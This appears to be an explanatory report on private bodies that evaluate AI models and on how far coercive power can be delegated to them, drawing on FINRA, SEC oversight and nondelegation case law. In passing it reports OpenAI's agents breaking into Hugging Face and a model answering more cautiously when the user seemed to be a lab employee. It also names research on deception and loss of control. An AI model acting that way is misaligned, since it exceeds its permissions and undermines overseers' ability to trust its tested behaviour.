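# Private Bodies That Evaluate AI: Delegated Functions and the Line Between Voluntary and Coercive Power

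## What private AI evaluators do and what makes a power coercive

A private AI evaluator is a non-governmental body that tests AI models or audits the companies that develop them. Most specialist evaluators are small nonprofits, though large consulting firms have also entered the field. They have worked largely at the invitation of developers, who decided what to do about the results. In 2026, US officials, legislators and the companies themselves began to propose official functions for such bodies, often modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Some proposals would give an evaluator little more than the right to inspect and to publish its findings, while others would let it keep a model off the market.

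Suppose an evaluator tests a new model and concludes that it is unsafe because it gives users working help with a dangerous pathogen despite the developer's safeguards. The evaluator might send the developer a private memo, publish the result, or withhold a certificate that customers like to see or that the law requires before release. If the law requires the certificate, the company cannot lawfully sell the model without it, and a private body has blocked the sale unless an official makes the final decision. Better testing cannot settle what may happen after the finding or who decides, because those are legal questions.

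### The work, the access and the money

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, verification and auditing. Evaluation means measuring or describing the properties of a model or of the organization that runs it. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a company says it used in training. An audit is a systematic examination of a company's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, which then gives outsiders some assurance that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. Evaluators also write their own standards. In December 2025, several of them founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards, and it has issued an initial statement, AEF-1.

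The field is small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that its entire specialist workforce, including government institutes, was a few hundred full-time staff. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by models, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on methods for looking inside a model. Two government offices do similar testing: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Bigger firms are now interested too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that Accenture does evaluations for Anthropic and that the defense contractor Booz Allen tests AI systems for its clients.

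What an evaluator can find out depends mostly on what the developer lets it see. With "black-box" access, it can only send a model inputs and study the outputs. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the text it writes before it answers). "White-box" access includes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A developer can also share training data, logs and internal documents. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only black-box access and worked under confidential contracts, which were negotiated case by case and also settled what the evaluators could publish.

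AI companies gave evaluators deeper access during 2026, but the companies set the terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. The terms can determine what an inquiry finds. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's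 premises, but the scope they had agreed with the company left out how the behavior arose in training, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) records. Evaluators can bypass the developer by waiting until a model is on sale and testing it as any customer could, which METR occasionally does.

Private evaluators get money from philanthropy and from the companies they examine. METR is funded by donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses funding from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free access to their models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, similarly takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models. In August 2026 it reported on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which encrypted hardware hid the questions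 from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. AVERI took no payment and published no safety score, and Google received a confidential report. For auditing on a larger scale, Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

### A ladder of functions

Proposals for private oversight of AI draw on eight functions, which can be roughly ranked by how much power they give the evaluator over the developer. They range from functions that do not change the developer's legal position to ones that let the evaluator end the developer's business.

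The first function is publishing findings. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from automated research and development was very low. METR wrote that it accepted this conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. The next function up is recommending fixes. The same review recommended that Anthropic question staff differently, survey more of them and offer finer-grained answer choices. No law required Anthropic to respond to the finding or the recommendations.

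To certify is to vouch that a company or model meets a standard. Firms already sell assurance about AI. In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads a company that offers accredited AI assurance, asks who audits the auditors. The usual answer is accreditation, which is a separate function because whoever accredits evaluators decides whose certificates count. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, with the government approving its standards.

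Writing rules is harder to classify as voluntary or coercive. AEF-1 is a statement by evaluators about evaluation, and it has only as much authority as readers choose to give it. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sketches a stronger arrangement in which a private organization writes and updates the standards for testing models, and a federal agency approves or reviews the most consequential ones, which developers could not ignore.

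At this level and above, the evaluator has power over people who may not want to deal with it. It might compel them to hand over records and answer questions. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts proposal that would give independent verification organizations, which are private evaluators with an official role, advance access to models and the power to question developers. An evaluator might also fine a company, or exclude it from the market by blocking a release or revoking a legally required certificate. The AI examples of fines and exclusion are still hypothetical. The Cato essay lists both among the powers that an "AI FINRA" could hold.

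The imaginary pathogen test can sit on any of these rungs, with the same staff, the same prompts and the same result:

| Function | What the private body does after the bad result | Where that leaves the developer in law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a finding | Releases its report | Unchanged, though customers may leave |
| Recommend a fix | Proposes stronger safeguards | Free to decline |
| Certify | Refuses a certificate | Unchanged, unless a law or contract makes the certificate matter |
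| Accredit | Strikes off another evaluator that had passed the model | Needs a new evaluator, if the law demands an accredited one |
| Write rules | Turns the test into a standing requirement | Bound, if a law gives the rule force |
| Compel records | Orders the developer to produce logs and answer questions | Must comply or face a penalty |
| Fine | Imposes a penalty | Owes money |
| Exclude from the market | Blocks the release | May not sell the model |

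Most of the difficulty is in the middle rows, where the classification depends on the conditions introduced by "if" and "unless." A certificate is a marketing aid until a legislature makes it a condition of release. The people who issue it then control entry to a market, even if their work has not changed.

The change matters more because "unsafe" is partly a judgment. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability and often don't state their criteria for passing or failing a model. The measurements are also uncertain. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that researchers at Transluce varied a model's apparent user and found that its behavior shifted slightly on average, with more cautious answers when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. Other experts can dispute the threshold and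 method behind a finding that is only an opinion, but once the law requires a pass before a model can be sold, whoever sets the threshold is in effect making law.

### Four terms and three questions

Four terms describe different features of these arrangements rather than degrees of a single feature. An arrangement is *voluntary* if the company can decline or leave it without legal penalty. An evaluation is *advisory* if it has no legal effect until a public official decides to act on it. A function is *delegated* if a law or agency has assigned it to a private body and attached a legal consequence to it. Power is *coercive* if its holder can change what someone may lawfully do, or penalize them, without their consent.

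A legislature can force a company to undergo an audit and still leave the auditor's conclusions advisory. Illinois, for example, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and to publish summaries. The state compels the audit, but this does not by itself give the auditor any power to punish. A delegated function need not be coercive either. A law might protect companies that pass a private evaluation from some lawsuits, without changing the legal position of other companies.

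Three questions sort out most cases. Can the company refuse? What does refusal cost it? And does a public official make the final decision?

Six companies have committed under the White House accord on AI to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. No statute penalizes a company for refusing, so any pressure to comply has to come from elsewhere, such as concern for its reputation or the wish to stay on good terms with the administration.

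The consequences of refusing can also make a formally voluntary choice nearly compulsory. Stockbroking firms join FINRA as members, but the Cato essay observes that most of them cannot practically do business outside it, so expulsion may amount to exclusion from the industry. An AI developer would be in the same position if the law let it release a model only as a member in good standing of some private body.

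If an agency must approve a private body's decision but lacks the staff to examine it or the power to change it, the private body has decided the matter, even if a public official signs the approval. So the last question has to cover whether the official sees the evidence and can say no, both under the statute and in practice.

### The case for delegation and the case against it

Brundage and colleagues argue for delegation on the grounds that most governments struggle to match private salaries, keep specialists and follow the pace at which models change, and that spreading oversight across several institutions avoids concentrating power over AI in one. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), adds that regulatory procedure is slow, that the science of evaluation needs investment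 on a scale that government institutions are poorly suited to provide, and that other countries might accept an independent evaluator's verdict more readily than the US government's. A private body can also keep its methods and staff when administrations change. The Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and changed its emphasis in 2025, after a change of president. These are good reasons, but many of the people who signed *Frontier AI Auditing* work for evaluators, which stand to gain from the system it recommends. The shortage of experts is also not limited to government. Irwin reports that there are too few qualified people to staff the strongest proposals, and Britain's public institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, is larger than METR or Apollo Research was at the start of 2026.

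The objections to delegation are capture, weak accountability and constitutional limits. An evaluator that depends on a company for money or access has a reason to go easy on it. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had a lot to lose by displeasing its client, which paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting in the period before Enron collapsed. Refusing payment removes only part of the problem. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's employees was a recipe for "cultural capture", and Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. A private body also doesn't answer to voters, and as long as its contracts are confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell what it agreed to leave out. The constitutional objection is narrower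 but may be the hardest to overcome. As the Cato essay summarizes the law, Congress generally cannot give private parties coercive authority and leave them unsupervised, but courts have accepted private help in regulation where public officials keep the ultimate authority.

Most of the case for delegation concerns who should run the tests. Expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities does not qualify anyone to set fines or close businesses, and a government can buy that expertise while keeping those decisions for itself. Only the argument from speed also supports delegating the decisions, because requiring an official to review each result would cause delay. The Cato essay argues that a loosely supervised private body wields public power without accountability, while a tightly supervised one takes on the delays it was meant to avoid. It proposes that a federal agency either keep the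 power to impose sanctions and exclusions or promptly review them before they take effect.

That division works only if the agency can form its own view. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its legal authority over the Boeing 737 MAX, but it delegated so much of the work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts, according to figures Brundage and colleagues cite. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency's interests perceived "undue pressure" from management. Two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing was checking its own product, a conflict of interest that an independent evaluator would not have had. But an agency that relies on an independent evaluator could still end up approving conclusions that nobody on its staff is able to question.

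## How securities self-regulation turns private rules into binding ones

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their books, fines them and can end their careers, yet its *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) describes it as "not part of the government". Its rules bind brokers because of two provisions of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended. One makes it nearly impossible to sell securities to the public without joining FINRA, and the other requires FINRA to submit its rules to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can approve or reject them.

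### Why brokers join

A broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or on its own account, has to register with the SEC. Under the federal statute published on govinfo, its registration does not take effect until it joins a registered securities association. A firm that trades only on one exchange can join that exchange instead, and the SEC can exempt others. FINRA is the only such association for the general brokerage business, so most firms that deal with the public have to join it.

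The counterargument is that nobody has to be a stockbroker. In *Between Contract and Command*, López-Bermúdez (2025) treats FINRA's authority over firms as largely a matter of contract, because they apply to join and explicitly agree to follow the rules. Firms do consent, but only in a limited way, since they cannot negotiate the rules or choose another regulator. López-Bermúdez does not think consent alone justifies expulsion, and argues that the SEC or a court should decide such cases afresh.

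Individual brokers have even less choice. The firm is the member, but its brokers must also register with FINRA, which can bar them from working for any member firm. FINRA oversees about 630,000 brokers. Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth* (2026) reports 3,184 member firms in 2025, down from 3,394 in 2021. During 2025, 163 firms left and 98 joined.

### Who pays and who governs

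The industry pays for its own supervision. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) forecasts operating revenue of $1,623 million and operating expenses of $1,224 million. About two-thirds of the revenue comes from regulatory fees, which depend on a firm's gross income, trading volume and number of brokers. Most of the rest comes from charges for services such as registration and qualifying exams. Exchanges and other regulators also pay FINRA about $114 million to do work for them. After a voluntary buyout in 2025, FINRA budgeted for fewer than 4,000 staff.

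Compulsory fees remove one weakness of private auditing, because a broker cannot switch to a more lenient regulator the way a company can replace its auditor. Brokers do have influence as a group, because their representatives sit on the board that approves the fees. That board recently returned $150 million to members. FINRA also earns more when its members trade more, whether or not the trading benefits their customers.

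Fines are a small part of FINRA's revenue. Its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts the year's total fines at $74.2 million. A regulator that depended on fines would have a reason to impose them, so FINRA budgets as if it will collect none and does not base staff pay on them. It may spend fine money only on certain purposes, including better technology, training and investor education, and the board or its finance committee must approve each use.

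The board has 22 seats. According to FINRA, 10 belong to the industry, 11 to public members and one to the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large ones. The board appoints the rest, including all the public governors, from candidates chosen by its own nominating committee, and government officials appoint no governors.

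FINRA's public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or a self-regulatory organization, but past ones are allowed. Current public governors include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley and two former heads of the SEC division that oversees trading. The chair, Scott Curtis, holds an industry seat. He is chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James Financial, and FINRA's large member firms reelected him as a governor in 2026.

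Industry seats on FINRA's board do not make member firms immune from fines. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* describes a $26 million fine on two companies of the online broker Robinhood, about a third of FINRA's total fines that year. Robinhood's chief legal officer, Dan Gallagher, now sits on FINRA's board.

### From a draft to a binding rule

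A rule can begin with FINRA's staff, its members or the SEC. FINRA's departments and committees redraft the proposal before the board votes on whether to advance it. In December 2025, for example, FINRA (2025) announced that the board had approved three proposals, on matters such as electronic delivery and protecting customers from financial exploitation. The board may ask for public comment at this stage. Staff then revise the text or file it with the SEC.

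Filing starts a timetable that the U.S. Code sets out in *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the codified version of section 19 of the Exchange Act. Under section 19(b), FINRA must explain the basis and purpose of its proposal. The SEC publishes a notice and invites comments from anyone interested, and the time limits run from that publication. For a proposal published on March 1, they would fall as follows:

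| Time after publication | Date | What the SEC may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | March 31 | May approve from this date, or earlier for a good cause that it explains |
| 45 days | April 15 | Must approve, disapprove or open proceedings on whether to disapprove |
| 90 days | May 30 | Must do the same, if it has used the full extension |
| 180 days | August 28 | Must decide, if it has opened proceedings |
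| 240 days | October 27 | Must decide, if it has extended those proceedings as far as it can |

The SEC can extend a deadline by publishing its reasons or by getting FINRA's agreement. If it misses a deadline, the law treats FINRA's proposed rule as approved. The rule can therefore become binding even though no public official has decided that it should.

The legal test also limits what the SEC can demand. The SEC must approve a proposal that it finds consistent with the Exchange Act and the regulations under it, even if it would have written a better rule, and must disapprove one if it cannot make that finding. Hammond (2016) writes in *Double Deference in Administrative Law* that when the SEC has doubts, FINRA usually agrees to more time and the two sides negotiate.

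A FINRA rule has the force of law once the SEC approves it. It can override conflicting state law, and a federal court in California wrote in 2012 that such rules have "the force and effect of a federal regulation". A broker who breaks one faces a penalty, just as they would for breaking a rule written by the SEC.

FINRA can put some changes into effect immediately by filing them. These include interpretations of existing rules, fees (even those charged to non-members), purely administrative changes, and any other categories the SEC adds. The SEC then has 60 days to suspend a change. If it does, it must open proceedings on whether to approve or disapprove the change.

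The effect of this shortcut became clear in a dispute over market data prices between trade associations and stock exchanges, which are also self-regulatory organizations. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected an SEC order approving a market data fee because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. Congress changed the law that year so that fees took effect on filing. When the associations challenged new fees, the SEC declined to suspend them, and in 2013 the same court held that it had no power to review that choice. Someone could still challenge a fee in a later enforcement case, but data users could no longer challenge it directly in court, as they had successfully done in 2010.

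The shortcut has limits. FINRA fined and expelled a firm, Fiero Brothers, which refused to pay. FINRA sued to collect, relying partly on a rule it had filed as a housekeeping matter, without full notice and comment. In 2011 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled against FINRA. It held that the Exchange Act did not give FINRA the power to sue for fines, and that a rule creating such a power was too important to count as housekeeping. FINRA's ability to collect a fine therefore depends heavily on whether the payer wants to stay in the industry.

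Section 19(c) lets the SEC add to a FINRA rule, delete part of it or abolish it without waiting for a proposal, though it must first give notice, take public comment and offer an opportunity for an oral hearing. Hammond calls this power "little used". In 1990 the D.C. Circuit struck down an SEC rule made under it that would have required exchanges to protect the voting rights of shareholders in listed companies. The court held that the SEC had exceeded its authority by regulating corporate governance. Still, the power matters in negotiation, because FINRA knows that the SEC can write the rule itself if they cannot agree.

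### An ordinary disciplinary case

FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) records 970 risk-based examinations of member firms in 2025 and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations with a specific cause. Suppose examiners find that a small brokerage has been overcharging its customers. Many cases end in a settlement, but if this firm contests the findings, FINRA's enforcement department files a complaint and a hearing panel considers the evidence.

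The panel belongs to an office that FINRA keeps separate from its enforcement staff. People from member firms can serve as adjudicators in some cases, so a broker may have to defend itself before people who work for its competitors. Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body, and FINRA's board can review the council's decision.

The firm, which until now has dealt only with FINRA, can appeal to the SEC. The SEC reviews the case *de novo*, meaning that it decides afresh and owes FINRA no deference. It can uphold the sanction, change it, cancel it or send the case back. If the firm loses again, it can go to a federal court of appeals. FINRA cannot, so it has no way to challenge the SEC's decision to reduce a penalty. Hammond argues that this could weaken penalties across the industry over time, because a court never hears the argument that the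 SEC was too lenient.

The SEC's de novo review is a strong safeguard, but it comes at the end of a long process, and a small firm may run out of money or patience before then. Fiero Brothers never appealed to the SEC.

FINRA uses its power to exclude much more often against people than against firms. In 2025 it barred 187 individuals, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. The figures in FINRA's *Key Statistics* add up to 1,102 bars and 19 expulsions over the previous five years. Some of the expelled firms may have been failing already, but the timing of the SEC's review can decide whether a healthy firm survives. That timing is the issue in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, in which a brokerage challenged FINRA's attempt to expel it before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

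### How the government took more control

American brokers were regulating themselves long before the SEC existed. López-Bermúdez recounts that 24 New York brokers promised in the Buttonwood Agreement of 1792 to trade only with one another and to charge a commission of at least a quarter of one percent. The agreement helped them trust each other and fixed their prices. Their successors adopted a constitution in 1817 and fined or excluded members who broke the rules.

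Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the crash of 1929 had discredited the exchanges' supervision of themselves, but it left the exchanges considerable discretion. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended the same approach to the over-the-counter market, where dealers traded with each other directly rather than on an exchange. Under that law, the SEC registered the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", in the hope of never having to use it.

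In those years a broker could refuse to join the NASD and stay in business, and from the 1960s the SEC directly supervised firms that were not members. Congress ended that option in 1983.

After scandals and crises exposed gaps in the private system, Congress in 1975 made more exchange rules and disciplinary decisions subject to SEC approval or review. It also gave the agency more power to rewrite private rules and to enforce the law itself. The Cato Institute essay calls this shift "federalization," in which the private body continues to do the daily work while the government increasingly determines the rules. The present body dates from 2007, when the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange, with the SEC's approval.

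### The Nasdaq affair

The powers Congress granted in 1975 did not prevent the system's best-documented failure. In the early 1990s the NASD both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. These dealers, called market makers, quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, called the spread, was a cost to investors and income for dealers.

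Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz, examined 1991 quotes for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of the stocks, dealers almost never used an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Traders used the full range of eighths for similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges.

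Avoiding odd eighths kept the spread at 25 cents or more. If the best buying price was $20 and the best selling price was $20¼, any dealer could have won customers by offering to sell at $20⅛, and with many dealers competing in each stock, somebody should have. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares at the wider quotes paid $250 for the round trip instead of $125. Christie and Schultz tested other explanations, such as differences in trading activity, but these did not account for the pattern. The quotes could not prove an agreement, so the economists only raised the question of whether the dealers were colluding implicitly.

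An innocent explanation became harder to believe after newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. Dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft promptly started using odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half, as Christie and Schultz showed in a second paper with Jeffrey Harris.

The Justice Department brought a civil antitrust case against 24 dealer firms and settled it in July 1996. The SEC's own report on the NASD and Nasdaq, published the next month, found that dealers had followed a pricing convention and harassed colleagues who narrowed the spread in breach of it. It also found that the NASD had known of evidence of the convention but failed to act on it properly, and that dealers had too much influence over how the association regulated. Meanwhile, the NASD had energetically pursued small firms whose rapid electronic trading annoyed the dealers.

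The SEC censured the NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. The association agreed to spend another $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its governing board. It had already moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary, on the advice of a committee led by the former senator Warren Rudman. The SEC also changed the trading rules to make dealers display customers' orders that beat their own prices. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

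FINRA no longer has quite the same conflict of interest, since the NASD sold Nasdaq and the proceeds became the basis of FINRA's financial reserves. But the affair also counts against the SEC, which supervised the NASD throughout and had wide powers to intervene. Two academics were the first to find the pattern, and they could find it because they had access to the dealers' quotes. Confidential contracts would prevent outsiders from checking an AI evaluator in this way.

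### Deference by the agency and then by the courts

Hammond criticizes the "double deference" that FINRA's rules receive in ordinary cases. The SEC tends to defer to FINRA, and courts tend to defer to the SEC, so a broker or investor who objects to a FINRA rule may never find a public body that will review it afresh.

The evidence on the SEC's oversight of FINRA is mixed. Congress's auditors found only one case between 2009 and 2011 in which the SEC disapproved a rule, and neither body had a formal process for checking whether existing rules worked. But the SEC might reject few rules because FINRA changes its drafts to satisfy the agency or withdraws the ones that would fail. Hammond acknowledges these negotiations but objects that FINRA's momentum behind a rule makes it hard for outside commenters to change anything. Criticism of the SEC's oversight is weaker for disciplinary cases, where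 the SEC owes FINRA no deference.

Other private regulators face looser supervision. The National Futures Association, which regulates firms that trade futures, can put a rule into effect ten days after the Commodity Futures Trading Commission receives it, unless the commission decides to review it. One study of ten years of these rules found that nearly all took effect without intervention. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes reliability standards for the power grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must give "due weight" to the corporation's technical expertise, and if the commission disapproves of a standard, it can only send it back. Hammond reports that such standards took more than three years on average to develop, so private rule-making is not always fast.

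Courts can add their own deference to an agency's. In a 2001 case, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had decided to review the futures association's disciplinary rulings under a lenient standard rather than afresh. A federal appeals court deferred to the commission's reading of the statute and upheld that decision. In a 2015 case about the power grid, another appeals court relied on the energy regulator's expertise and on the hundreds of pages of explanation in the record. Hammond accepts that this record was careful but worries that courts will reward agencies for long records without checking the reasoning in them.

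Part of this criticism is out of date because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court left in place earlier decisions that had relied on the practice. Courts still give agencies considerable room on questions of fact and technical judgment, where a private regulator's expertise matters most.

Courts have also shielded the NASD from lawsuits by treating it as private when someone accused it of violating constitutional rights, and as something close to a government body when someone sued it for damages. Hammond notes that a self-regulatory organization can have more protection from lawsuits than the agency that supervises it. Whether Congress may give a private body so much authority depends on the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional limit on unsupervised private power.

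FINRA defends itself first on practical grounds, arguing that its members' knowledge improves its rules, that its technology can monitor trading across markets in a way no single firm could, and that taxpayers pay nothing for its work. It also points to supervision by the SEC, which examines its work and oversees its budget and governance, while Congress's auditors check how well the SEC does so. The claim about expertise is persuasive, especially for detailed trading rules. It is true that taxpayers don't fund FINRA, but brokers can pass its fees on to their customers.

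In its brief in the Alpine case, FINRA argued more broadly that Congress may delegate some government authority to private organizations and that the practice has deep roots in American history, according to Bloomberg Law's *FINRA Defends Self-Regulatory Model as Dating to Founding of US* (2023). FINRA warned that Alpine's theory "threatens to cripple" dozens of other self-regulatory organizations. That is a serious reason for a court to be cautious, though it does not answer Hammond's complaint about the quality of supervision. The history is also less reassuring than the brief suggests. The New York Stock Exchange kept fixed commissions, which began with the Buttonwood brokers, until the SEC ended them in 1975.

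## How far rule-making can be handed to a private body

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can draft rules for an industry as long as a public agency decides whether they take effect. The current law comes mainly from the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), which relied on two coal cases from 1936 and 1940.

### Coal and tobacco

In 1935 Congress tried to steady the coal industry by letting its biggest members set terms of work for everyone. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum hours with the representatives of more than half the miners, the other producers had to follow those hours. A similar agreement in each district could fix minimum wages. Joining was optional in name, but every company owed a 15% tax on its coal, and only those that joined got nine-tenths of it back. No official could reject the hours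 or wages that the majority chose.

The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). It called the scheme "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private businesses whose interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would govern. A large producer might vote for a wage it could easily afford but that would ruin a smaller rival.

Three years later the Court upheld a law that also depended on a private vote. The Tobacco Inspection Act let the Secretary of Agriculture designate auction markets where nobody could sell tobacco until a federal inspector had graded it. The Secretary could designate a market only if two-thirds of the growers voting in a referendum agreed. Warehouse owners and auctioneers in Oxford, North Carolina, objected that growers were making law for them. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court held that Congress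 had made the law and merely set a condition for applying it. The growers could keep inspection out of their market but had no say in what the inspectors required.

Meanwhile, Congress had rewritten the coal law. Boards of coal companies now proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, disapprove or modify them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court found this "unquestionably valid" because the boards worked under the commission's authority and surveillance. The industry still proposed the prices and probably knew more about them than the commissioners did, but no price was binding until the commission adopted it.

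### Amtrak and the private veto

The coal cases did not address a private body whose role falls between deciding alone and merely proposing. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had such a role. It runs most of its trains on track owned by freight railroads, which federal law requires to give its trains priority. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write standards together for punctuality and other aspects of performance. Persistent lateness could lead to a federal investigation and an order for a freight railroad to pay Amtrak damages. If Amtrak and the agency could not agree on the standards, either could ask for an arbitrator, whose decision would be binding.

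The agency therefore could not issue a standard that Amtrak opposed unless an arbitrator sided with the agency. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit, treating Amtrak as a private company, held that this arrangement was unconstitutional because it made Amtrak the agency's equal. The court wrote that a private party may help write regulations only as an aid to an agency that keeps the discretion to approve, disapprove or modify them.

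The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2015 because Amtrak is part of the government for constitutional purposes. The president appoints most of its board, with the Senate's consent. The D.C. Circuit struck the law down again in 2016, partly because due process forbids giving a self-interested company regulatory power over its competitors. In 2018 the court removed the arbitration clause and upheld the rest, since without the clause nobody could impose a standard that the agency rejected.

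The 2013 ruling no longer has formal force, but its test is still in use. Judge Duncan (2026) applied it in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The Amtrak dispute is also the best authority for the idea that a private body may not hold a veto over an agency's rules. In *Currin*, however, the tobacco growers did have a kind of veto. The two can be reconciled if the objection is to a private body bargaining over a rule's contents, because the growers could only accept or refuse a rule that public officials had written.

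### The phone-bill case

The Universal Service Fund subsidizes communications for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies must pay into it and can pass the charge on to their customers. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate by dividing the fund's projected expenses by the companies' projected revenue. The rate for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2%, so a company that expected $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million.

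Both figures come from the Universal Service Administrative Company, a private nonprofit that adds up companies' revenue projections and estimates what the subsidies will cost. If the nonprofit overestimated expenses by a tenth and the FCC failed to notice, the carrier in this example would pay an extra $252,000. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the FCC had let a private company set the charge.

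Six Supreme Court justices disagreed, finding that the FCC controlled the administrator because it appoints the board, approves the budget and decides afresh any challenge to the administrator's actions. The administrator may not make policy and must ask the FCC what to do when a rule is unclear. The justices found that the FCC also controlled the rate. The administrator reports its expense estimates at least 60 days before the quarter begins and the revenue figures at least 30 days before, and the FCC can revise either before it calculates and publishes the rate.

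The challengers argued that private figures could become law without official action, because a regulation treats the published rate as "deemed approved" after 14 days. The Court answered that by then the FCC had already reviewed the figures and published the rate, so the 14 days only gave it a last chance to change its mind. That answer works for the phone charge, but it would not cover a private rule that takes effect only because an agency missed its deadline. The securities statute allows FINRA's proposals to take effect that way, and the phone-bill decision does not settle whether this is valid.

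The Supreme Court also held that courts must examine an agency's discretion separately from its reliance on a private company. Under the doctrine that limits what Congress may hand to a public agency, the statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. The Court rejected the Fifth Circuit's view that the FCC's broad discretion and its reliance on a private company were unconstitutional in combination, even if each was lawful alone. If Congress gave an agency wide discretion over AI safety, the agency's use of a private adviser would therefore not make the law invalid if both arrangements were lawful on their own.

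### Three supervising agencies

A private regulator's constitutional position depends heavily on what its supervising agency can do about a draft rule it disagrees with. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative, but other agencies have had less power over the rules of the private bodies they supervise.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose standards bind the companies that run the power grid. The grid links 5,800 major power plants through more than 450,000 miles of high-voltage lines, according to figures in Hammond's *Double Deference in Administrative Law*. NERC's standards were voluntary until Congress created this arrangement in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

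Nothing NERC proposes takes effect without FERC's approval. FERC has to consider whether a proposal is reasonable and in the public interest, so it can refuse a standard because it thinks the policy is bad. It cannot rewrite a standard that it sends back, but it can order NERC to propose one on a particular subject.

FERC can order NERC to propose a standard, as it did after gunmen fired on transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, in April 2013. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for the physical security of important sites, and NERC met the deadline. FERC approved the standard that November but told NERC to remove the word "widespread" from a key phrase, because it might exclude sites that needed protection. A determined agency can get most of what it wants this way, though it has to wait for the private body to draft the standard.

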